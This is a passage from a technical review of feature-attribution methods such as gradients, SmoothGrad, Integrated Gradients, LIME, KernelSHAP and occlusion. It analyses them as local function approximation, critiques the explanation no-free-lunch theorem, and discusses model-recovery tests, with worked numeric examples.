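| x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Majority at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0, 0) |

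For the product, occlusion gives each of the three features a score of 1, although the total output is only 1, because removing any one feature reduces the output to zero. In the majority function, any two features are enough, so removing one changes nothing and all scores are zero. These zeros correctly describe the effect of removing one feature, but they don't mean that the model ignores its inputs. Computing the scores takes only M + 1 evaluations of f, or 61 for an image with 60 patches.

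## What the eight methods share and where they differ

All eight methods fit a linear surrogate to f. They differ in where they fit it, how they measure the error, and the scale on which they report the weights. The table lists their scores for the example function at (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0). LIME uses an intercept and a kernel width of 1 here. The last column divides each contribution by the feature's value, so all its scores are slopes.

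| Method | Neighborhood | Loss | Scale | Scores | Sum | Top feature | Scores as slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | Gaussian, σ → 0 | gradient matching | slope | (7, 4) | 11 | x1 | (7, 4) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian, σ = 1 | gradient matching | slope | (11, 4) | 15 | x1 | (11, 4) |
| C-LIME | Gaussian, σ = 1 | squared error | slope | (11, 4) | 15 | x1 | (11, 4) |
| Gradient × Input | end of the line from the baseline to the input | gradient matching | contribution | (7, 8) | 15 | x2 | (7, 4) |
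| Integrated Gradients | whole line | gradient matching | contribution | (2.33, 2.67) | 5 | x2 | (2.33, 1.33) |
| LIME | all masks, with more weight near the input | squared error | contribution | (3.92, 2.92) | 6.85 | x1 | (3.92, 1.46) |
| KernelSHAP | masks that keep one feature, with the sum fixed at 5 | squared error | contribution | (3, 2) | 5 | x1 | (3, 1) |
| Occlusion | removals of one feature | squared error on the drop in output | contribution | (5, 4) | 9 | x1 | (5, 2) |

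### Scale, neighborhood and loss

Vanilla Gradients and Gradient × Input differ only in scale, but that is enough to change which feature ranks first. All eight methods rank x1 first if we convert their scores to slopes, but some still disagree if we convert them to contributions. Vanilla Gradients becomes (7, 8) and ranks x2 first, while SmoothGrad becomes (11, 8) and ranks x1 first. A common scale makes the scores comparable but doesn't guarantee that the rankings agree.

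The score of x1 is 7 under Vanilla Gradients and 11 under SmoothGrad only because the two methods use different neighborhoods; their loss and scale are the same. A difference in neighborhood also explains why the scores are two thirds lower under Integrated Gradients than under Gradient × Input.

The three mask methods all give x1 exactly 1 more than x2, because x1 alone raises the output by 1. They differ in how they credit the 4 units that require both features. KernelSHAP assigns 2 of these units to each feature, LIME assigns 2.92 and occlusion assigns all 4. The amount grows as a method puts more weight on masks near the input, where the other feature is usually present.

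SmoothGrad and C-LIME are the only two of the methods that differ only in their loss, and they agree because their noise is Gaussian. We can see the effect of the loss in other cases by turning Integrated Gradients into LIME with a very wide kernel, one change at a time. All scores below are contributions, and the squared-error fits include an intercept.

| Fit | Scores |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching on the line (Integrated Gradients) | (2.33, 2.67) |
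| Gradient matching on the whole rectangle between (0, 0) and (1, 2) | (2.33, 2) |
| Squared error on the same rectangle | (2.23, 2) |
| Squared error on its four corners (LIME with a very wide kernel) | (3, 2) |

Moving off the line reverses the order of the features. Switching the loss from gradient matching to least squares lowers x1's attribution by only 0.1, because least squares gives the term x1³ a slope of 0.9 on the rectangle instead of its average slope of 1. Moving to the corners then raises x1's attribution by 0.77, mostly because x2² averages 2 over the corners and 4/3 over the rectangle. So for this smooth function, the neighborhood matters much more than the loss. The loss would matter more for a decision tree, since gradient matching on the rectangle would give every feature an attribution of zero.

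### Infidelity, an earlier unification

Yeh and colleagues had derived several of these methods from a single objective in 2019. Let I be a random perturbation that we subtract from the input. The infidelity of a vector of scores φ is

INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x0) − f(x0 − I)) )² ]

The dot product I·φ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and f(x0) − f(x0 − I) is the actual drop. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives the best scores:

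φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[ I · (f(x0) − f(x0 − I)) ]

The formula requires the matrix E[I Iᵀ] to be invertible. Yeh and colleagues write it differently, replacing the drop with I times the average gradient between x0 − I and x0, which has the same value. They therefore describe the result as a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients. They prove four special cases, here with a zero baseline:

| Perturbation I | Best scores |
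|---|---|
| a small amount ε in one random feature, as ε → 0 | the gradient |
| the full value of one random feature | occlusion, after multiplying by the input |
| the values of a random set of features, drawn with the Shapley kernel | Shapley values, after multiplying by the input |
| the whole step from the baseline to the input | any scores that satisfy completeness after multiplying by the step |

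The occlusion case is easy to check on the example function. The perturbations are (1, 0) and (0, 2), each with probability ½. Removing x1 lowers the output from 5 to 0, and removing x2 lowers it from 5 to 1, so the infidelity is

½(φ1 − 5)² + ½(2φ2 − 4)²

It is zero at φ = (5, 2). Multiplying by the input (1, 2) gives (5, 4), the occlusion scores.

Without an intercept, the LFA version of Shapley values gives (8, 7) if we add 10 to f everywhere. The infidelity version avoids this because it uses only drops in output, so the constant cancels. The perturbation that removes nothing has infinite weight but adds no error, since its predicted and actual drops are both zero. The perturbation that removes both features forces the contributions to sum to 5. The two single removals have drops of 5 and 4, and the closest contributions that sum to 5 are (3, 2).

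In the last case of the table, the only requirement is φ1 + 2φ2 = 5. The slopes behind Integrated Gradients, (7/3, 4/3), meet it, but so do many others. When the matrix has no inverse, Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse, which selects the shortest solution. For the example function, this is (1, 2), or (1, 4) as contributions. Their proposed new method, which adds a little Gaussian noise to the baseline, gives nearly the same answer, so neither approach reproduces Integrated Gradients.

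Yeh and colleagues also used infidelity to design an explanation for a particular question. They made images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen participants then tried to infer from explanations which half a model used. They were right 88% of the time with the scores that minimised infidelity for removing a whole half, and 47%, 50% and 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which is about chance. The study is small, and the perturbation removed exactly the halves that the question concerned, so it better supports fitting the neighborhood to the question than using infidelity as a general measure of quality.

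### How infidelity relates to LFA

Infidelity fits changes from f(x0), while LFA fits outputs or gradients. The difference is smaller than it appears. If we define the surrogate

g(x) = f(x0) + φ·(x − x0)

then infidelity is exactly the expected squared error between f and g at x0 − I. It is thus an instance of LFA in which the surrogate has to equal f at the input. It also meets the framework's own conditions, since f and g take the same input and the loss is zero exactly when they agree throughout the neighborhood.

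Infidelity covers more of the eight methods than Yeh and colleagues listed. If I is Gaussian with mean zero, then by Stein's lemma the formula for φ* reduces to the average gradient, so the best scores are those of SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which are (11, 4) at σ = 1. Masks from LIME's neighborhood give scores close to LIME's, (4.15, 3.15) instead of (3.92, 2.92) at σ = 1. The scores differ because the surrogate has to equal 5 at the input, whereas LIME's surrogate equals 4.71 there.

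The two frameworks differ on Integrated Gradients because its scores depend on derivatives in directions off the path, while infidelity uses only outputs of f.

Han and colleagues describe earlier work as connecting only two methods, only perturbation-based methods, or only gradient-based methods. They do not cite Yeh and colleagues, who had connected perturbation-based and gradient-based methods in 2019 by showing that one squared-error objective yields gradients, occlusion and Shapley values under different perturbations. In 2022, Han and colleagues added the gradient-matching loss, which they believe was new to interpretability, and used it to derive Integrated Gradients. They also placed LIME and C-LIME in the same framework, proved the no-free-lunch theorem, and proposed model recovery as a way to choose among methods.

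### Methods that the framework excludes

Han and colleagues leave out several popular methods, the simplest of which is unsigned gradients. We can write unsigned gradients as a fit that minimises the expected value of (|∇f| − w)², but this loss is not valid because it can be zero when the linear model does not match f. For f(x) = −3x, the best w is 3, which gives a loss of zero, although 3x and −3x agree only at 0.

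DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass scores backwards through a network, layer by layer, under rules that replace the ordinary chain rule. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline, and LRP keeps the total score constant from layer to layer. Han and colleagues object that two networks computing the same function can receive different scores, so the scores cannot be an approximation of the function. For inputs that are never negative, for example, these two networks are identical:

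max(0, x1 − 1 − x2) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − x2)

Both networks' outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies the scores that pass through a unit by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. The first network has one unit, whose input rises from −1 to 1 and whose output rises from 0 to 1, so the factor is ½ and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In the second network, the inner unit has a factor of 2/3 and the outer unit has a factor of 1, so the scores are (2, −1). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

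The objection applies to the rules in general, but not to every explanation they produce. Zhang and colleagues point to a proof that two excluded methods, DeepLIFT with this rule and one variant of LRP, give the same scores as Gradient × Input, an included method, when a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero.

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero when passing them back through ReLU units. Han and colleagues exclude it from LFA partly for the same reason as DeepLIFT, and partly because theoretical work had found that its scores do not depend on the model. Measurements by Yeh and colleagues complicate the second reason, because in one test guided backpropagation predicted the model's response at least as well as some methods inside LFA. On 50 ImageNet photographs with random squares removed, it had an infidelity of 0.15, against 0.25 for the gradient and 0.24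 for Integrated Gradients, with all three methods' scores multiplied by the image. The lowest infidelity they obtained was 0.04. On two sets of smaller images, guided backpropagation did no better than the gradient.

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image. It weights the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds them up, and discards negative totals. Han and colleagues count it among the model-independent methods because it relies on gradients of the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Adding the same function of the input to every class score changes those gradients without changing the probabilities. This problem also affects Vanilla Gradients whenever f is a class score, so a stronger reason for excluding Grad-CAM is that its output depends on the feature maps of one inner layer, which f alone does not determine.

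### How literally the claim holds

Almost any attribution minimises some loss. For any vector of scores s, the loss ‖w − s‖² is smallest at w = s, even if s has nothing to do with the model. The claim that eight methods "all perform local function approximation" is therefore informative only if their losses compare f with g, which the validity condition is meant to ensure.

Several of the proofs by Han and colleagues use a loss that compares f at the perturbed input with g at the noise. For C-LIME, this means fitting w·ξ to f(x0 + ξ). On the example function, the fit returns the correct slopes of (11, 4) because the noise averages to zero, but the surrogate is 0 at the input, where f is 5. Adding an intercept corrects this without changing the slopes.

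With masks, the mismatch is mostly notational. A surrogate that takes the mask as input makes the same predictions as one that takes the perturbed input if each mask weight equals the other surrogate's slope for that feature times the feature's value. The equivalence fails only for a feature whose value is zero, because masking it doesn't change the input and so leaves its slope undetermined.

After these repairs, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and LIME are ordinary fits, KernelSHAP is a fit with two constraints, and Vanilla Gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are limits of fits. Occlusion is the weakest case, because its fit is exact for any f.

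The claim is therefore defensible for the methods, but not for all the losses as written. Han and colleagues also apply their condition unevenly. They reject unsigned gradients for an invalid loss but keep five methods whose losses don't satisfy the condition either. Unlike unsigned gradients, though, those five can be rewritten to satisfy it, at least in a limit.

### The unification in work of 2025 and 2026

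Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2022 paper, adopt LFA as the common framework for feature attribution. They reproduce its table of neighborhoods and losses, including the single scaling factor that leaves Integrated Gradients scores undetermined. They also extend the approach to training data. Datamodels fits a linear model to masks in which each entry stands for a training example. The output for a mask is the prediction of a model trained on only the examples the mask keeps. This is the same kind of regression as LIME's, but every mask requires training a model.

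*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) still treats local approximation as one of two main families of methods that need no access to a model's internals. In that paper, the family consists of LIME and its relatives, some of which take their neighbors from the dataset instead of generating them. None of the eight methods takes its neighbors from the dataset, though LFA's definition allows this.

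*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from LIME's weighted squared error and treats KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient as special cases. It credits these links to Lundberg and Lee and to Tan and colleagues. This version of the unification needs no gradient-matching loss, because minimizing squared error under Gaussian noise already gives the average gradient.

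A different common form comes from Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, which describes attributions as averages instead of fits:

scoreᵢ = ∫ w(q) · Δᵢ(q) dμ(q)

Here q ranges over a set of situations with measure μ, Δᵢ(q) is the contribution of feature i in situation q, and w(q) is the weight of that situation. For the Shapley value of x1 in the example function, the situations are the two orders of switching features on, and the contributions 1 and 5 average 3. For Integrated Gradients, the situations are the points on the line, and the contributions 7t² average 7/3. Fanale argues that every attribution that is linear and continuous in f must have this form for each feature. The result is compatible with LFA because the coefficients of a least-squares fit on a fixed neighborhood are weighted sums of the outputs of f.

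Standard Grad-CAM does not fit this form either, but for a different reason. It discards negative totals, which is a nonlinear operation. Fanale allows a version without that step. The paper also classes "saliency methods with smoothing" as nonlinear, which is wrong for SmoothGrad with signed gradients, because an average of gradients is linear in f.

Fanale combines the two kinds of average in a new method, which moves a set of features along a shared path and weights the sets as the Shapley value does. The method also has a locality kernel. When the kernel is constant, the scores for the example function are (5/3, 4/3). They sum to 3 although the output changes by 5, because the method attributes only half of the 4 units of change that require both features. Fanale derives the size of this shortfall for functions that are linear in each feature separately.

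Sarpong and Commey read Han and colleagues as showing that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. This claim is looser than the original, which concerns neighborhoods and losses and has only one test resembling an axiom, model recovery. Sarpong and Commey replace LFA's components with five choices: how to represent absent features, the baseline, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing scores backwards through a network. The list covers DeepLIFT, LRP and Grad-CAM, which LFA leaves out. But it omits the loss, so two studies could report identical choices and still get different scores, for example if both use uniform noise but different losses.

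## The no-free-lunch theorem for explanations

In the LFA framework, an explanation is the best fit on one neighborhood, so it need not be the best fit on another. Han and colleagues develop this observation into a no-free-lunch theorem, named after well-known results in optimisation and machine learning. The theorem gives a lower bound on the loss that any explanation must have on some neighborhood.

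### Statement and proof

The bound depends on how far f is from the surrogate class G as a whole. Let X be the set of all possible inputs. Each surrogate g has a largest loss over X, and d(f, G) is the smallest value that this worst-case loss can take:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x in X of ℓ(f, g, 0, x)

In this notation, x is noise added to a zero input, so ℓ(f, g, 0, x) is simply the loss at x.

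Now take an explanation g* that fits f closely on a first neighborhood Z1:

max over ξ1 of ℓ(f, g*, x0, ξ1) ≤ ε

Theorem 3 states that there is always a second neighborhood Z2 on which

max over ξ2 of ℓ(f, g*, x0, ξ2) ≥ d(f, G)

However well the explanation fits near the input, there is another neighborhood where its largest loss is at least the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in G can achieve over the whole input space.

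The proof has four steps:

1. Find the input x_adv at which g* has its largest loss over all of X.
2. Let the second neighborhood be the straight segment from x0 to x_adv, with the perturbed inputs spread evenly along it.
3. The segment contains x_adv, so the largest loss on it is the largest loss of g* anywhere.
4. Since d(f, G) is the smallest such maximum among all surrogates in G, and g* is one of them, the maximum for g* cannot be smaller than d(f, G).

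For example, take f(x) = x² on the interval [−1, 1], with the lines wx + b as surrogates and squared error as the loss. To find d, let e(x) be the error x² − wx − b. The errors at −1, 0 and 1 are 1 + w − b, −b and 1 − w − b, so the average of the two outer errors minus the middle one is 1 for every line. If every error is at most E in size, this difference is at most 2E, so E is at least ½. The horizontal line at height ½ reaches this minimum, and squaring it gives d = ¼.

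At x0 = 0.5, the tangent is g*(x) = x − 0.25, and its error is (x − 0.5)². On [0.4, 0.6], the loss is at most 0.0001. Over the whole interval, the error is largest at x = −1, where it is 2.25 and the loss is 5.06. The second neighborhood is therefore the segment from 0.5 to −1, and the largest loss there is about 20 times d.

A line with slope −0.5 fits this segment much better, and its loss stays below 0.08. The tangent has slope 1, so x gets a positive score on the first neighborhood and a negative one on the second.

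### The unused premise

The proof never uses the premise that g* fits f well on the first neighborhood. The number ε does not appear in the conclusion, and the four steps work for any member of G, including a line with a randomly chosen slope. The theorem therefore does not show that greater accuracy in one place requires less accuracy elsewhere.

For x² there is such a trade-off, and using the premise gives a much stronger bound. Any line whose loss is at most 0.0001 on [0.4, 0.6] must pass within 0.01 of f at both ends of that interval. At x = −1, such a line has a height of at most −1.09, while f is 1. Its loss there is therefore at least 2.09², or about 4.37, whereas the theorem guarantees only 0.25.

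The search for the worst input is also unnecessary. If the second neighborhood is the uniform distribution on [−1, 1], every line has a loss of at least ¼ somewhere in that interval, by the definition of d. This one neighborhood satisfies the theorem for every explanation, so the bound reflects a limitation of linear functions and doesn't show whether g* is a good choice among them.

### The worst point and the average

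The theorem bounds the largest loss on a neighborhood, but the eight methods minimise the expected loss, which can be much smaller. For example, f(x) = x²⁰ on [−1, 1] can be explained at 0 by its tangent, the horizontal line at height 0. The argument with the points −1, 0 and 1 gives d = ¼ again. The loss of the tangent reaches 1 at x = 1, but f is close to zero on most of the segment from 0 to 1, so the expected loss on that segment is 1/41, or about 0.024. This is about a tenth of d, so the tangent fits the second neighborhood well by the measure that LFA uses to choose explanations.

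If f and the loss are continuous, we can close this gap by concentrating the second neighborhood around x_adv instead of spreading it along the segment. The expected loss then comes as close to the maximum as we like.

The maximum may not exist. On the whole real line, the gap between x² and any straight line grows without limit, so d is infinite and the segment has no worst input at which to end. The theorem's premise can fail for the same reason. Gaussian noise can produce arbitrarily distant inputs, so for the example function the largest loss of a SmoothGrad or C-LIME surrogate is infinite at every σ above zero.

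### How far away the second neighborhood may be

In the example with x², the second neighborhood extends to a distance of 1.5 from x0, in an interval of length only 2. For a photograph, X contains every possible grid of pixel values, and the input where the explanation fits worst may look like static. Few users expect an explanation of one prediction to hold for such an input.

We can make the theorem local by replacing X with the inputs within a distance r of x0. For x² at 0.5, the best line has a worst-case loss of r⁴/4, as long as these inputs stay inside [−1, 1]. At r = 0.1, the loss that the theorem guarantees is only 0.000025, which is negligible.

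*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) describes the same dependence on width. Simple functions approximate f more easily as the neighborhoods shrink, and the error is trivially zero when a neighborhood is a single point. A function that is easy to interpret should allow a good fit even on wide neighborhoods. A user who wants to know how far an explanation can be trusted learns more from how this local version of d grows with r than from the value of d over the whole input space.

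### Masks and linear models

Han and colleagues write that their proof makes no assumptions about the input domain and applies to both discrete and continuous inputs. But the segment consists of continuous noise added to x0, which masks cannot produce. The definition of d also assumes addition, because under multiplication a zero input combined with any x is still zero.

The theorem's conclusion can be false when neighborhoods are made only of masks. Take f(x) = x² on [−1, 1] again, with x0 = 1 and baseline 0. The only perturbed inputs are 0 and 1, and the line g(x) = x equals f at both, so its loss is zero on every such neighborhood, although d is still ¼.

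The theorem holds for masks if we treat the set of masks as the whole input space and let the second neighborhood be the single worst mask. The example function has outputs 0, 1, 0 and 5 at the masks 00, 10, 01 and 11. For any linear surrogate with an intercept, adding the errors at 00 and 11 and subtracting those at 10 and 01 gives 4, so at least one error is at least 1 in size. The lowest possible worst-case loss is 1, which LIME attains with a very wide kernel because its surrogate −1 + 3ξ1 + 2ξ2 differs from f by exactly 1 at every mask. The worst-case loss is 4 for KernelSHAP and 16 for the occlusion surrogate that equals f at the input.

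If f belongs to G, then d = 0 and the bound only requires the loss to be non-negative. Han and colleagues note that one explanation can then be optimal on several neighborhoods.

### The theorems it is named after

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search for a good input to an unknown function. The inputs and the possible outputs form finite sets. At each step, the algorithm uses the outputs seen so far to choose an input that it has not yet tried. Their main result is that for any two algorithms a and b, and any sequence of m outputs,

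Σ P(outputs | f, m, a) = Σ P(outputs | f, m, b)

where both sums run over all possible functions f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the outputs seen therefore has the same average for every algorithm.

For example, there are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. If the goal is to find an input with output 1 within two tries, every algorithm succeeds on exactly six of the eight, whichever two inputs it tries.

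The equality depends on including all the functions. If the outputs never decrease from the first input to the last, only four functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. An algorithm that starts with the last input now succeeds on three of them, while one that tries the first two inputs succeeds on two. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, cite a proof by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley that the equality holds for a set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that reordering the outputs of any function in the set gives a function in the set. The four functions above don't meet this condition, since they include 001 but not 100. Igel and Toussaint showed that only a negligible fraction of all sets of functions meet it.

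Similar theorems exist for supervised learning, where an algorithm must predict outputs it has not seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule is right on all three days in exactly one history, wrong on all three in another, and wrong on half of the days on average across the eight.

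They object that giving all histories equal probability means assuming that nothing can be learned from the past. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems do not recommend a uniform distribution over problems, which he regards as a tool for comparing algorithms and studying other distributions. He argues that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is applied to.

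Theorem 3 concerns one function and one fixed explanation. It does not average over problems or compare methods. An equality like that of Wolpert and Macready would also be false for explanations. For example, the derivative of x² on [−1, 1] lies between −2 and 2, so under gradient-matching loss, a surrogate with slope 10 has a loss of at least 64 at every input, while one with slope 2 has a loss of at most 16. The surrogate with slope 10 is therefore worse on every neighborhood.

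An explanation also fails for a different reason than a learning algorithm, which fails because it has not seen the outputs it must predict. Someone explaining a model can run f on any input, but the explanation fails because G is too simple to match f.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a weaker result that is closer to Theorem 3. For every learning algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another algorithm performs well. In the textbook version for classification, if the algorithm sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least ¼ and another algorithm makes no errors. Hirata (2025) formalised a textbook theorem of this kind in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

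Theorem 3 shows only that an explanation does badly on some neighborhood, not that another explanation would do better there. For example, when the second neighborhood is the whole interval [−1, 1], no line fits x² well.

### When no explanation is best on both neighborhoods

A simpler fact supports the practical claim that the choice of explanation depends on the neighborhood. If g1 is the only surrogate with the smallest expected loss on one neighborhood, and a different surrogate, g2, is the only one with the smallest expected loss on another, then no single surrogate is best on both. This argument requires neither a worst-case distance nor a distant input.

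The example function at (1, 2) is a case in point. Under gradient-matching loss with Gaussian noise, the best weights are (7, 4) as σ approaches 0 and (11, 4) at σ = 1. We can also calculate the cost of using the wrong weights. If w* is the best weight vector on a neighborhood, any other vector w has the expected loss

E‖∇f(x_ξ) − w‖² = E‖∇f(x_ξ) − w*‖² + ‖w − w*‖²

At σ = 1, the loss is 96 for (11, 4) and 112 for (7, 4).

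The same formula gives the trade-off that Theorem 3 lacks. The excess of w on a neighborhood is its loss there minus the smallest possible loss. For two neighborhoods with best weights w1 and w2, the excesses of any w add up to at least ½‖w1 − w2‖². Here that minimum is 8, and the midpoint (9, 4) attains it. Moving from the midpoint towards w1 or w2 lowers the excess on one neighborhood and raises it by more on the other.

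On the wider neighborhood, using the plain gradient instead of the best weights increases the loss by only a sixth. Most of the loss remains even with the best weights, because the gradient of f varies too much for any linear function to match.

Both conditions, uniqueness and difference, are necessary. With a single shared scaling factor, any two scores that sum to 5 are optimal for the fit meant to produce Integrated Gradients, so KernelSHAP's scores of (3, 2) are optimal for both fits. The best fits can also coincide when f is not linear. For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the gradient is (x2, x1), and averaging it over independent Gaussian noise leaves it unchanged. The same weights are therefore optimal for every σ, although no linear function equals f. Whether two neighborhoods require different explanations depends on f as well as on the neighborhoods.

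Han and colleagues also illustrate Theorem 3 with perturbation tests, in which the ranking of methods changes with the perturbations. Because the theorem does not rank methods, that result is relevant to the simpler fact above instead.

### What must be specified besides the neighborhood

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighborhood is "futile", because no universal best explanation exists. This is right whenever the best fits differ between the neighborhoods a user might care about, but the support for it comes from that difference, not from Theorem 3.

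The surrogate that attains d(f, G) has the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs, but using it still means choosing a neighborhood (the whole input space) and a criterion (the worst case). For x² on [−1, 1], this surrogate is the horizontal line at height ½. It gives x a score of 0 at every input, so it describes the function as a whole and doesn't explain any particular prediction.

They add that once the neighborhood is specified, the corresponding instance of LFA returns the best explanation. That is true only if the instance also fixes the loss and the surrogate class, as their own recipe for designing explanations requires. For the example function with x1 at 0 or 2, the best slope was 8 under squared error and 10 under gradient matching.

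The surrogate class matters just as much. Leaving out the intercept changes LIME's scores and raises d for x² on [−1, 1] from ¼ to 1. If we instead add a product term, the surrogate ξ1 + 4·ξ1·ξ2 equals the example function at every mask, so the best worst-case loss over the masks falls from 1 to 0. This surrogate assigns 1 unit to x1 and 4 to the pair, so we don't have to divide those 4 units between the features.

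Sarpong and Commey conclude more broadly that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they recommend reporting every ranking or heatmap with the assumptions behind it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take a similar view of learning algorithms. They argue that many standard algorithms take a model class as input alongside the data, and that we can only require them to perform as well as possible relative to that class.

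Even when all these choices are explicit, the best fit may misrepresent the model's behavior at the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) tested a local linear fit on a function that behaves differently on either side of x1 = 0. A second feature lowers the output whenever x1 is negative. But for inputs with x1 between −0.4 and 0, the fit gave that feature a clearly positive score, presumably because the neighborhood included points where x1 is positive.

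## Choosing a method: the model-recovery test and the experiments

When f belongs to the surrogate class, a perfect explanation exists, and Han and colleagues use this case to choose among the methods. Their guiding principle is model recovery, which they describe as a sanity check. A method passes if the fitted surrogate g equals f for some distribution of the method's type of noise, such as a Gaussian of some width. All eight methods use linear surrogates, so the test depends on what each method returns for a linear model.

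### Recovering a linear model

For f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + 2x2 at the input (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0), the weights w are (3, 2). The output is 7, of which x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes 4, so w ⊙ x0 is (3, 4).

The gradient is (3, 2) everywhere, so Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad return (3, 2) for any σ. C-LIME also returns (3, 2), because cov(a, w·a) equals Σw, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives back w. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input average the same constant gradient but multiply it by the input, which gives (3, 4).

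For the mask methods, the mask (ξ1, ξ2) produces the output 3ξ1 + 4ξ2. This is linear in the mask, so KernelSHAP and LIME without a penalty fit it exactly with the scores (3, 4), whatever the kernel. Occlusion also gives (3, 4), since removing x1 lowers the output by 3 and removing x2 lowers it by 4.

The three methods with additive noise therefore pass the test, and the other five fail. The test can't be used to rank the three that pass or to choose σ. A method can also pass without using the function's behavior near the input. For example, a method that always reported the gradient at the baseline would pass, although for the function x1³ + x1·x2² it would return (0, 0) at every input.

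### Changing the loss

The five methods fail because their losses compare f at the perturbed input with g at the noise. Han and colleagues propose replacing g(ξ) with g(x_ξ), which gives these losses:

- for the path methods, ‖∇f(x_ξ) − ∇g(x_ξ)‖², with both gradients taken in ξ
- for the mask methods, (f(x_ξ) − g(x_ξ))²

The surrogate at the perturbed input is w·(x0 ⊙ ξ), and its gradient in ξ is w ⊙ x0. The expected loss of the path methods becomes

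E‖ x0 ⊙ ∇f(x_ξ) − x0 ⊙ w ‖²

Both terms now contain the factor x0, so the best w is the average gradient itself. Integrated Gradients loses its final multiplication by the input, and Gradient × Input becomes Vanilla Gradients. For the mask methods, the change divides each score by the feature's value. All five then return (3, 2) for the linear model.

The corrected scores are slopes, so they no longer satisfy completeness. For the example function at (1, 2), corrected Integrated Gradients gives (7/3, 4/3), which sums to 11/3 while the output changes by 5.

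The correction also requires every feature to be nonzero. At the input (1, 0), neither scaling nor masking changes x2, so the loss is the same for every weight on x2 and the fit can't recover the 2. Such inputs are common in the data Han and colleagues use, where zero is each feature's lowest value.

### The sine example

Han and colleagues consider masks unreliable for continuous inputs even with the corrected loss. In their example, f and the surrogates are sums of sine waves, Σ sin(wᵢxᵢ). Suppose there is one feature, with x0 = 1, and f has weight π. The masks allow only the inputs 0 and 1, and sin(πx) is zero at both. A surrogate with weight 0 or 2π fits these outputs perfectly. No choice of kernel helps, because the masks still allow only those two inputs.

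They state that the failure occurs for all weights of size nπ/x0 or more, where n is an integer, but the outputs vanish only when the weight is an exact multiple of π/x0. The ambiguity is also wider than their condition suggests, because two points are never enough to determine the frequency of a sine wave. With x0 = 1 and w = 1, the masks give the outputs 0 and 0.84, and a weight of π − 1, about 2.14, gives the same two outputs.

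Gaussian noise of any positive width solves this problem in principle, because two different sine waves differ somewhere in every interval. The gradient at the input is not enough on its own, because sin(πx) and sin(3.70x) both have a slope of about −3.14 at x = 1.

None of the eight methods fits sine waves, however. With linear surrogates and the corrected loss, the mask methods recover every linear model at any input without zeros. The example is a warning against combining masks with richer surrogates. It adds little to the case against LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion as people use them, beyond the known problem that mask methods can't detect what f does between the baseline and the input.

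### Advice by type of input

From the recovery test, Han and colleagues derive advice for three types of input.

| Inputs | Recommended methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or the two path methods with the corrected loss | they recover linear models, and masks can fail even with the corrected loss |
| Binary | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | continuous noise produces values that the model can't take |
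| Discrete, with more than two values | a new method with discrete noise | continuous noise is invalid here too, and masks can fail as in the sine example |

Within each row, the user still has to choose a neighborhood that suits the purpose.

For binary inputs, the mask methods recover a linear model only if every feature is 1, because masks can switch features off but not on. For 3x1 + 2x2 at (1, 0), they produce only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the scores are (3, 0). To recover the weight of x2 too, the noise has to switch features on as well as off. In LFA, the user can choose an operator that flips every feature marked by ξ. All four possible inputs then occur, and the fit returns (3, 2). For a text classifier with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, though, flipping would mostly add words that the text doesn't contain, and a user may prefer scores for only the words that are present.

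The number of a defendant's earlier offences is a discrete feature. Gaussian noise could turn one offence into 1.4, while a mask only compares the actual number with zero. A new method could raise or lower the number by one and fit a line to the outputs by least squares. If the model is linear, this would recover the feature's weight.

Many tables mix these types. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on datasets where 37% of the features were categorical on average. The advice doesn't cover such tables, although a user of LFA could give each feature its own type of noise.

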